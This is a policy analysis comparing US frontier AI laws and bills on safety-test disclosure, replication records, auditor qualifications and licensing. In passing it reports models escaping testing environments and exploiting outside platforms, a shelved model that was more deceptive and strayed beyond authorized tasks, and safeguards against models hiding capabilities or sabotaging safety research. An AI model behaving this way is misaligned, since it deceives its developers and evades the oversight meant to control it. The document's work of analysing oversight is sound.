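# Evidence standards, auditor qualifications and regulator data access in frontier AI laws

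## The laws compared and the gaps in checking developers' claims

Frontier AI laws require the developers of the most capable AI models to write, publish and follow a plan for preventing catastrophes. California enacted the first American one, SB 53, in September 2025. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own, and members of Congress have proposed federal versions. The state laws all rely on documents that developers write about themselves, so the laws' value depends a good deal on whether anyone outside the company can check that the documents are true and the plan is good enough.

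This reliance on company documents was partly a political choice. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine state, European and voluntary schemes by the think tank CSIS, found that all nine include a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. The strictest American bills failed, and those that became law mostly require what the leading companies were already doing.

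### Models, tests and documents

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning. The amount of computation is a crude stand-in for danger, but a developer can calculate it before testing the model.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Testers might give a model fifty computer break-in tasks and count how many it completes, or try to persuade it to help with a nerve agent after it refuses. The results are easy to misread. A low score on the break-in tasks could mean the model is harmless, or that the testers gave it poor tools and too little time. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably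 measure what assessors want to measure.

A frontier AI framework is the developer's published document on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. In it, the developer sets thresholds (capability levels at which a model could become dangerous) and describes the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them. The framework also covers matters such as responding to incidents and protecting the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to run a copy. Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that California asks developers how they "approach" these topics and New York how they "handle" them, and that neither law prescribes any particular test.

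The framework describes a company's general method, while a transparency report covers one model. Developers must publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. It includes basic details such as the release date and supported languages. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (the Illinois Act), the largest developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

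Catastrophic risk has a narrow meaning in these laws. The Illinois Act defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
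- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

California and New York use nearly the same definition. It excludes harm from information that is already public in similar form, as well as slower or more diffuse harms such as discrimination or loss of privacy. A developer can comply with all three laws without publishing anything about these slower or more diffuse harms.

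### Why the developer's own account needs a check

Under such a law, the developer chooses the thresholds, designs and runs the evaluations, interprets the scores and writes the summary. It also loses money if its conclusion delays a release. The conclusion may still be correct, but a reader of the summary has no independent way to check it.

The laws punish lying. The Illinois Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation by a large developer and up to $3 million for each later one. But the attorney general first has to learn that a statement is false, and without some outside check, can learn it only from a whistleblower, a leak or an accident. Penalties for false statements also do nothing about sincere mistakes,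 which can happen because a weak test can reassure an honest developer as thoroughly as it reassures the public.

The Center for Democracy and Technology argues that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise than a company has in-house. But it does not solve the measurement problem, because an outside assessor who uses the same poor test will get equally poor results.

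### Status, dates and scope of each instrument

The table shows the legal position in early December 2026. Several rows concern bodies that check developers, such as independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are outside assessors approved by government.

| Instrument | Status | Main dates | Who falls under it | Responsible agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Law | Signature September 29, 2025; in force since January 1, 2026 | Frontier developers, with most duties on those above $500 million in yearly revenue | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General |
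| New York RAISE Act | Law | Signature December 2025; amendment March 2026; in force from January 1, 2027 | Same tiers, for models with a link to New York; exemption for university research | Department of Financial Services; Attorney General |
| Illinois Act (SB 315) | Law | Signature July 2026; registration from January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 | Frontier developers, with most duties on those above $500 million in yearly revenue | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
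| California SB 813 | Law | Signature September 9, 2026; criteria for IVOs due by January 1, 2028 | Auditors that seek designation as a California IVO | Government Operations Agency |
| California AB 1405 | Law | Signature September 9, 2026; registry due by January 1, 2029 | Auditors of AI systems | Government Operations Agency |
| Virginia HB 797 and SB 384 | SB 384 is law, as a study only | 2026 session | No developers under SB 384 | Joint Commission on Technology and Science (for the SB 384 study) |
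| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill in House committee | Introduction July 23, 2026 | Frontier developers, with two higher tiers by revenue and AI spending | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | June 2026 | Frontier developers above $50 million in revenue, with more duties on large ones | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Department of Commerce |
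| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley-Blumenthal) | Senate bill | Introduction September 2025 | Developers of systems that took more than 10^26 operations to train | Department of Energy |

No law in the table yet requires a frontier developer to give an outside auditor access. Illinois will be the first to require it, in 2028. Until then, checks on frontier developers depend on what the developers publish and report, and on SB 53, the only one of the three state frontier laws with framework duties in force during 2026.

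California's two September laws regulate those who audit AI developers but do not require developers to hire them. SB 813 directs the Government Operations Agency to set criteria for designating IVOs, and it expressly does not require any developer to use one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an unregistered person may not offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from January 1, 2029. SB 813 defines that as an audit of the internal controls an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) calls the two laws "new audit requirements", which is accurate for auditors but misleading about developers' obligations.

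The demand may come later. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reports that Newsom ordered state agencies on September 18 to develop safety regulations for AI. The state released the recommendations required by the order on November 18, and *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) outlines them. The state would set baseline standards itself, and companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

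These recommendations are not binding, but they mark a sharp change. In June 2026, CSIS reported that the shutdown duty had lost its support and that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contained it. Newsom's own administration now recommends a version of it, citing dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.

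Early versions of Virginia's SB 384, considered in the 2026 session, would have set up a licensing system for independent verification organizations (IVOs). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the enacted version only directs a legislative commission to study the idea.

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed scheme for outside checks of any bill before Congress. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the Great American AI Act, a broader draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. The bill covers only frontier models and leaves out the draft's provisions on matters such as AI-related layoffs and workforce training. It would also bar states from imposing new duties of the same kind as its own.

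Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the bill. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action after the bill's referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to introduce it again. The same deadline applies to the bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Theirs is the only one in the table that would have a federal department run its own testing program and bar developers from deploying an advanced system without taking part.

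### Which developers count as large

Every frontier developer has some duties under the state laws, chiefly to publish transparency reports and to report serious incidents. Only a "large frontier developer" must have a framework. Illinois defines this as a company that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. California and New York use the same revenue figure.

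The FRONTIER Act bill measures developer size differently. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, it uses both revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliates. Large developers have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending. Very large developers have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, an average of about $1.7 billion and $3.3 billion a year, respectively. Each tier carries the duties of the ones below it. Large developers would need a framework and a yearly compliance audit, an outside check of whether they do what the law requires. Only very large developers would also need a federal IVO to judge whether their safeguards are good enough.

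The two approaches cover different companies. An investor-funded start-up that has spent $1.5 billion on AI in three years and earned $60 million would be a large developer under the federal bill. Under the Illinois Act it would be an ordinary frontier developer, which does not have to write a framework or undergo an audit, however capable its model is. A retailer with $3 billion in yearly revenue that has spent $400 million building one frontier model would be large under the Illinois Act but not under the federal bill. If the aim is to cover whoever builds the most dangerous models, spending seems the better measure, because it reflects work on the models, while revenue includes sales of everything the company makes.

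The bill would let the Under Secretary raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds by rule, but Trahan's office mentions no power to lower them. If more efficient training methods produced a dangerous model using fewer than 10^26 operations, Congress would presumably have to amend the law to cover it.

### Seven verification gaps

A verification gap is a point at which a developer's safety claim could be false or insufficient and an outsider could not tell. Seven such gaps matter for comparing these laws. The examples are invented, but each could happen under at least one of the instruments in the table.

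1. Disclosure: outsiders cannot see what the developer tested. A transparency report gives the conclusion of a biological weapons test but not the questions, the number of attempts or the tools the model had.
2. Accuracy: the results are false or selective. A developer runs the same hacking test five times and publishes the lowest score.
3. Adherence: the developer does not follow its framework. The framework promises a security review before every release, and managers skip one to meet a launch date.
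4. Adequacy: the developer follows its framework, but the framework is too weak. Extra safeguards begin only when a model can design a weapon unaided, so a model that can take a novice most of the way goes on sale without them.
5. Coverage: the checks miss unreleased models, or the time between reports. A company uses a new model internally for eight months to write its software, and no transparency report falls due because no customer has access.
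6. Independence: the checker depends on the developer. An auditing firm earns most of its income from one AI company and softens a finding to keep the contract.
7. Regulator information: the state lacks the facts it needs to act. A thief copies a model's weights, nobody has been hurt yet, and the developer therefore owes Illinois no incident report.

The last example follows from the Illinois Act, which counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The fifth follows from the definition of "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Illinois does require large developers to send the state periodic summaries of their risk assessments for internal use of their models, so the coverage gap there is narrower for officials than for the public.

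A measure that closes one gap can leave a related gap open or even widen it. The clearest example involves adherence, whether a developer follows its framework, and adequacy, whether the framework's safeguards are good enough. The Illinois Act penalizes large developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to keep their promises but also to promise less. A company whose framework commits it to "consider appropriate mitigations" will almost never be in breach, and an auditor who checks only adherence would have to pass it. The FRONTIER Act bill would partly address this by giving the Under Secretary 180 days to start setting minimum requirements for every framework, but these would help only to the extent that someone knows what an adequate safeguard is.

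Similarly, fuller disclosure doesn't guarantee accuracy. Outside researchers can use a more detailed report to spot a test that was too easy or numbers that are inconsistent, but they can't use it to detect any test runs the developer left out. For that, someone has to see the company's own records or run the test again.

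## What developers must publish about their safety tests

The three state laws and the FRONTIER Act bill all rely on the same two documents, the framework and the transparency report, and describe them in nearly the same words. All four require developers to disclose a fair amount about their procedures but very little about their tests, which limits what an outside researcher can spot in a transparency report.

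### The ten framework topics

Only large developers have to publish a framework. SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, lists ten topics on which they must describe their approach:

- how the framework uses national, international and industry standards;
- the capability thresholds, and how the developer assesses models against them;
- the safeguards it applies in response to those assessments;
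- how it reviews the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
- its use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- when it updates the framework, and how it decides that a modified model needs a new transparency report;
- security for unreleased model weights;
- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
- the internal governance that makes staff follow all this;
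- risks from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight.

The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

The law requires developers to write about these topics but sets no level of performance for any of them. According to the California State Assembly's committee analysis of an earlier draft, the bill "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. So a company that never hires outside testers can apparently satisfy the topic on third parties by writing that it doesn't.

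Illinois copied the ten topics, with effect from 2028. New York copied them too, but its amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, adds that the framework must describe them "in detail". That requirement could give New York's attorney general at least an argument against a framework that is too vague for a developer to violate.

The FRONTIER Act bill, published by the Office of Rep. Trahan, has nine topics. It leaves out the separate topic on risks from internal use, and on that subject covers only the decision whether to use a model internally. It also has no separate topic for applying safeguards, although two of its topics depend on the developer having them. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements could cover both omissions.

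### Who has to report on tests

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report, but the state laws don't require developers below the revenue threshold to include anything about safety tests. Their reports need only give the company's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use.

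Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and any other steps they took under the framework for that model. The statutes require these summaries only from large developers, although Gluck's comparison chart lists them as a duty of every frontier developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only build on someone else's model are not frontier developers.

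So a start-up with $200 million in revenue and one of the most capable models in the world has to tell Californians which languages the model speaks. It does not have to tell them whether it tested the model for help with nerve agents. (The civil penalties in all three state laws reach only large developers, so the start-up risks little under them even if it publishes nothing.)

The federal bill would require every frontier developer to report, among other things, its assessments, their results and any third-party involvement. This appears to extend the duty to smaller developers, but the bill refers to assessments conducted under "the frontier AI framework at issue", and only large developers need a framework. A smaller developer could argue that it has no such assessments to report. Congress should clarify this before passing the bill.

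The developer also has considerable say over when a report is due. Under the state laws, its own framework explains how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. The bill would have the Under Secretary set the criteria for that decision instead. But it would let a developer delay publishing the report for a model it deploys confidentially for security reasons, as long as the Under Secretary gets the report in the meantime.

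| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Illinois Act | FRONTIER Act bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Large developers, ten topics | Large developers, ten topics "in detail" | Large developers, ten topics | Large developers, nine topics |
| Basic facts about a released model | All frontier developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Risk assessments, results and outside involvement | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers | All frontier developers, on its face |
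| Machine-readable format | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Test records that allow replication | No | No, though the first version had this | No | No |
| Reach of the false-statement ban | Any statement on catastrophic risk | Any statement on catastrophic risk | Any statement on catastrophic risk | The transparency report only |
| Must the developer know the statement is false? | No | No | No | Yes |

### What a summary can leave out

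The state laws require four summaries but don't define "summary" or set a minimum level of detail. A large developer releasing a new model could therefore arguably comply by publishing only that it assessed biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks under its framework, that the model stayed below every threshold, that an outside firm ran some of the tests, and that the developer applied its usual safeguards.

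The leading developers voluntarily publish far more than the four instruments require. None of them requires a developer to publish its test protocols, the number of questions or attempts, the effort it made to draw out the model's abilities, or the tests that went badly.

The number of questions matters because small tests are noisy. If a model answers 60% of 33 questions correctly, the usual margin of error is about 17 percentage points either way, which is wide enough that the model could be above or below most thresholds.

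Drawing out a model's abilities, which evaluators call elicitation, matters even more. It includes writing better prompts, giving the model tools, allowing repeated attempts and switching off its refusals. A low score after half an hour of elicitation is a very different finding from one after three weeks, but the two look identical in a summary. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, also warn about developers that report results only for models with safeguards in place. These results make a model look safer than it will be once somebody gets around the safeguards.

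An accurate test result can still mislead. OpenAI's report on its o3 model, released in April 2025, included a virology test in which models troubleshoot laboratory protocols. OpenAI used a multiple-choice version with one correct answer per question. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, so the new model looked no more capable than the old one. SecureBio, which made the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must select every correct answer. When SecureBio ran that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that the easier version may have hit its ceiling. OpenAI had disclosed the format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. But a statutory summary could have omitted the format, leaving outsiders no reason to recheck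 the result.

### How far practice falls short of a scientific standard

STREAM, a standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts, illustrates what a useful report would contain. It covers chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring method. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: the threat the test relates to, how the testers built and graded it, elicitation, the model's performance, how that performance compares with a human or other baseline, and the interpretation of results.

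Many of STREAM's criteria cover basic details, such as how many questions a test had, which version of the model the testers used and with which safeguards active, how many times they ran the test, and how uncertain the score is. A few are more demanding. STREAM asks developers to state what results would prove their conclusion wrong and whether they committed to this before testing. It also asks how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether they had any notable disagreements about them.

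The state laws clearly require something like one of these 28 items, the overall conclusion about the model's risk, though a generous reading might find two or three. The California legislature's findings in SB 53 call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" because not all developers were reporting enough, but the law made reporting mandatory without standardizing it.

Reed and colleagues scored three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, each of them written before the standard existed. At least one of the reports met 16 of the 23 criteria in their tally at least in part, and eight in full. Individual tests did much worse:

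| Model report | Criteria met at least in part, for one test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 on its best-documented test; 8 of 22 on another |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 at most |
| Google DeepMind Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 at most |

No report met the remaining seven criteria even in part. None gave an example question from a benchmark, full details of elicitation, or concrete conditions that would falsify its conclusions. The Opus 4 report, for instance, described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons without showing one, so a reader could not tell whether the test called for looking up facts or planning an attack. The Gemini report compared the model's scores with those of earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added the expert scores, Gemini turned out to beat the experts on three of six tests and to come roughly level on the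 other three. (On one of the tests the experts had faced a harder version, which flatters the model a bit.)

These three reports were among the most detailed of their time, and some companies had published nothing comparable for their flagship models. The scores predate SB 53, so they don't measure the law's effect. They show that even the best voluntary reports of 2025 fell well short of what a reviewer would need, though they went well beyond the legal minimum of 2026.

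The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a broader measure, shows a similar pattern. It scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models, including training data, computing power and use after release. In the 2025 edition, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, the average was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The edition had new indicators and new companies, so the fall in the average may overstate how much behavior changed. The range of scores is more informative. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose most of what the index covers and stay in business, but most of its competitors have chosen not to.

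There are decent arguments against writing a standard like STREAM into law. Details of a weapons test might help someone who wants a weapon. Published questions can leak into training data and spoil the test. And evaluation is a young field, so a statute that fixed 28 criteria in 2025 might force developers to keep reporting on obsolete methods. McCaslin and colleagues address the secrecy problem by having the developer give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish that body's statement about them. Obsolescence seems harder to address, and is probably better left to a regulator that can revise its rules than to a legislature.

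### The replication clause that New York dropped

Two earlier bills took a different route, which avoided most of these objections. They required developers to keep good records without publishing them.

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have required a developer, before releasing a model or putting it into use internally, to record its specific tests and results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". The developer would have had to keep these records for as long as the model was available plus five years, according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The bill also provided for yearly audits with access to unredacted material.

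The RAISE Act, as introduced in March 2025 in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), contained almost the same replication clause and also required a yearly audit. The legislature removed the audit requirement but kept the replication clause. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the version in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), which includes the clause, into law on December 19, 2025.

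New York soon repealed the replication requirement. Hochul had negotiated an amendment with lawmakers that brought the act closer to California's SB 53, which has no such clause. She signed the amendment, which replaced the entire first version, on March 27, 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The first version was due to take effect 90 days after she signed it, which would have been March 19. On the dates alone, the replication requirement seems to have been in force for about a week.

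The public would have learned nothing directly from replicable records. Without the audit, the records would have stayed in the company's files until an investigator asked for them. After an accident or a tip from an employee, an investigator could have given them to an independent laboratory to rerun the test. Rerunning a test is one of the few ways to catch a false or selective result, and because nothing has to be published, trade secrets and dangerous information are much less of a concern. The current laws require developers to keep what they redact from published documents for five years, but a developer that never wrote down its elicitation method has no record of it to keep.

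New York could bring some of this back without new legislation. The amended act lets the new office in the Department of Financial Services consider further reporting and publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency.

### Machine-readable summaries

Illinois, unlike California and New York, requires large developers to provide their summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". The FRONTIER Act bill borrows this sentence a little carelessly, since it refers to "the summaries described in this subsection" when the rest of the subsection mentions only "information".

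Data is machine-readable if a program can extract each piece of it without a person reading the document. A spreadsheet with one row per test would qualify, but a chart pasted into a report as an image would not. If every developer published files of this kind, a researcher could compare scores across companies, track results on one test across successive models, or notice that a company had changed a number after publication without announcing it. Missing results would also be easier to spot as empty cells in a spreadsheet than as omissions from a written report.

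All of this depends on developers using the same fields, and the Illinois General Assembly specified none. One company's file might list the benchmark, the number of questions, the score and the number of runs, while another's might contain only the words "biological risk: below threshold". Both files would be machine-readable, but a program could compare almost nothing between them. The federal bill is more promising because it would let the Under Secretary prescribe formats by regulation, and a list of required fields could include much of STREAM.

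Even a perfect format would not ensure that the contents are true, because a program can check a number against other published numbers but not against what happened in the laboratory.

### False and misleading statements

Readers can't check most of what a developer publishes, so they depend heavily on the rules against lying. The state laws and the federal bill differ more on these rules than on any other part of their publication requirements.

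Illinois, like California and New York, bans every frontier developer from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. Large developers must also not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban is not tied to any document, so it seems to cover a blog post, an interview or testimony to a legislature. The state does not have to prove that the developer knew the statement was false. The good-faith exception applies only if the statement was also reasonable under the circumstances, so it does not protect an executive who sincerely believes a test result that a competent person would have known not to trust.

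The FRONTIER Act bill covers much less. It applies only to transparency reports, in which a developer may not "knowingly make an inaccurate statement" or convey a false impression. It includes the same good-faith exception, but the exception has little effect because a person who knowingly writes something inaccurate is rarely acting in good faith.

Two hypothetical cases show the difference. In the first, a company's report claims that a model can't help with cyberattacks, based on a test that any specialist would have called useless. Illinois could argue that the claim was unreasonable, but under the federal bill the company would be safe unless someone there knew the claim was wrong. In the second, the report is accurate, but the chief executive tells a conference that the model passed every safety test, knowing that it failed two. That would clearly be a violation in Illinois, but it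 wouldn't violate the federal bill's false-statement clause because the executive made the statement at a conference.

The bill is stricter in two ways. It does not require the inaccuracy to be material, and its phrase "false impression" describes well what a selective report creates.

New York's first version required knowledge, as the federal bill does, but expressly covered "omissions" as well as statements. The amendment dropped both the knowledge requirement and the word "omissions". That made it easier to punish honest carelessness, but perhaps harder to punish a developer for leaving out a bad test. The state can still argue that a summary is misleading because of what it leaves out, if the state learns of the omission.

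### The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without special safeguards (Fortune, 2026). The framework requires these safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as such a model.

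OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In the safety report published with the model, OpenAI had explained that the extra safeguards are needed only when high cyber risk coincides with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. But it also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". No public enforcement action appears to have followed by early December 2026.

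Disclosure partly worked here. Without inside access, The Midas Project compared the company's promise with its report and found that they did not seem to match, which is how disclosure is supposed to expose a developer that departs from its framework. The comparison did not settle the question because both sides could cite the same ambiguous sentence.

SB 1047, an older bill, required a developer to state its commitments objectively and in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether it had followed them, and the RAISE Act as introduced had a similar provision. SB 53 has no such requirement. It also leaves open whether OpenAI's explanation changed the framework or only clarified it. OpenAI had to publish a modified framework and a justification within 30 days if the explanation made a material change, but had to publish nothing if it was only a clarification. A developer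 in this position will naturally call its explanation a clarification, and ambiguous wording in the framework would help it show that its statements about compliance were reasonable.

### A model that never came out

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal testing, according to a September 2026 Reuters report, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

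By this account, the company's checks worked. But neither the three state laws nor the federal bill would require a transparency report on GPT-6.1 Astra. The duty to publish one begins only when a model is released, and giving outside evaluators access doesn't count as release. Everything the public knows about the failed tests comes from the press and from what OpenAI chose to say.

The developer doesn't have to mention in the report on GPT-6.2 Astra that an earlier model failed, or explain what it changed, either, because the required summaries concern the model being released. This information matters because a dangerous model can pass a test by chance, and testing more models makes that more likely. If a test wrongly clears a dangerous model one time in ten, a developer that tests up to five equally dangerous models and releases the first to pass has about a 41% chance of releasing one.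 The published report would then describe only the model that passed. GPT-6.2 Astra may well be thoroughly repaired, but readers couldn't tell from the required summaries whether it passed because of the repairs or by luck.

SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act would have come closer, because both would have required developers to keep records before using a model for anything beyond training and evaluation, even if no customer ever used it. If OpenAI's staff had used GPT-6.1 Astra for ordinary tasks, the company would have had to keep records detailed enough for others to replicate its tests. The current laws instead require developers to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.

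In August 2026, OpenAI proposed that California's SB 53 require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems (Fortune, 2026). This requirement would cover a model like GPT-6.1 Astra long before any release, but would not by itself make the test results public.

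## Where an audit is required and who is qualified to do it

An auditor with access to a company's files could find what a summary leaves out, such as a test the model failed or a security review that managers skipped. Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an auditor starting in 2028 but leaves the choice of auditor almost entirely to them. California has two systems for vetting auditors but does not require any frontier developer to hire the auditors they vet.

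### How the requirement reached Illinois

SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act both required a yearly audit, but Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and New York's legislature removed the audit from the RAISE Act. The version of California's SB 53 that Newsom signed has no audit requirement either. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis for a July hearing, describes an earlier version of SB 53 that would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year. The auditor would have reported on whether the developer followed its own safety protocol, and the attorney general would have received the results.

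The committee also lists two bills outside frontier AI that had their audit clauses removed, SB 243 on companion chatbots and SB 503 on biased AI in health care. By July 2026, California had not enacted an audit requirement for any kind of AI system.

The committee found a possible explanation in a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups opposing AB 1405, the bill for a registry of AI auditors. The groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked comprehensive audit procedures, firm rules for auditors' professional conduct and enough resources for complex work. They wanted auditors to be certified professionals who face legal consequences for misconduct. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and by what standards, rather than a lack of interest in audits.

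This argument is partly right, but it also suits companies that would rather not pay for audits. Few people will build an auditing firm while nobody has to hire one, so a legislature that waits for the profession to exist before requiring audits could wait a long time.

Illinois was the first to require audits. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the bill, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. StateScoop reported that he argued states had to act because the federal government was unwilling to. Both companies will have to pay for their audits, so their support is fairly good evidence that large developers can accept the requirement, though it may also indicate that the requirement is mild.

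In March 2024 Anthropic wrote that some form of outside testing would probably become a legal requirement, but that it was "not obvious what would be appropriate or effective today". In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wanted the government to be able to block models that did badly. The Illinois audit is much narrower, since it checks whether a company complies with the law and doesn't require anyone to test a model.

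The public may also have to wait until late 2028 or even 2029 to see the first audit reports. The Illinois Act requires a large developer to "annually retain" an auditor from January 1, 2028, or from 90 days after the company first counts as large, if that is later. The developer must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it, but the law sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. The duty to have a framework begins on the same day as the duty to have an audit, so an auditor who started that day would have no history of compliance with the Illinois law to examine.

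The proposed FRONTIER Act would require compliance audits one year after enactment. A federal audit could come before the Illinois one only if the bill became law by the end of 2026, which looks very unlikely.

### The competence clause

The Illinois General Assembly requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", which includes experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. The FRONTIER Act bill has almost the same wording for the yearly compliance audit that every large developer would need.

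The second half of this clause concerns the firm's hiring history. A consulting firm that paid a safety researcher for a month of work in 2026 would have experience of contracting with an expert, and it could send a team of generalists to do the audit in 2028. The state could reply that such a team lacks "demonstrated competence", and a court might well agree, but the part of the clause on frontier expertise doesn't require the expert to take part in the audit.

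The developer decides who is competent to do the audit, and no official approves the auditor beforehand. The state can object only once the audit is over and it sees the report. The report must list the people who took part, describe the methods and the information they reviewed, and carry the lead auditor's signature. With that list, a journalist or an official in the attorney general's office can probably find out in an afternoon if nobody on the audit has ever worked on AI safety. Even then, the state's penalties would fall on the developer and not on the auditing firm.

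Still, a loose clause has advantages in a field this young. University groups, nonprofit testing labs and accounting firms can all offer audits without waiting for an agency to write rules. The state doesn't need its own experts to judge applicants, and it can't exclude a good method by mistake. The drawback is that a developer looking for an undemanding auditor can probably find one that qualifies.

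### What a federal license would require

The proposed FRONTIER Act would require very large developers to hire federal IVOs and would hold those IVOs to a much stricter standard. The bill text, published by Rep. Trahan's office, gives the Under Secretary 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules.

An applicant would submit a plan that covers:

- the benchmarks, metrics, technologies and methods it will use to assess developers;
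- how it will prescribe fixes for the problems it finds, and check that the developer makes them;
- how its methods will keep up with changes in frontier models;
- any subcontractors it intends to use;
- the technical qualifications of its own staff and of those subcontractors.

So the license would cover particular methods and people. Two IVOs could hold licenses for different approaches, which leaves room for better tests to emerge, but developers could also choose the approved method that suits them best.

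Before granting a license, the Under Secretary would have to find at least that the applicant has shown its independence from the AI industry and that "every element" of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models the IVO assesses reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. No applicant could meet the second condition if it is read literally, because an assessor can discover a weak safeguard and recommend a better one, but only the developer can install it. The Under Secretary would presumably accept a plan that reliably detects inadequate safeguards, and Congress could prevent some litigation by making that the requirement.

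The Under Secretary could also form panels of experts on specific catastrophic risks to advise on granting and revoking licenses. This is sensible because the relevant skills hardly overlap. Someone who can tell whether a virology test is too easy may be unable to judge whether a model could escape from its testing environment.

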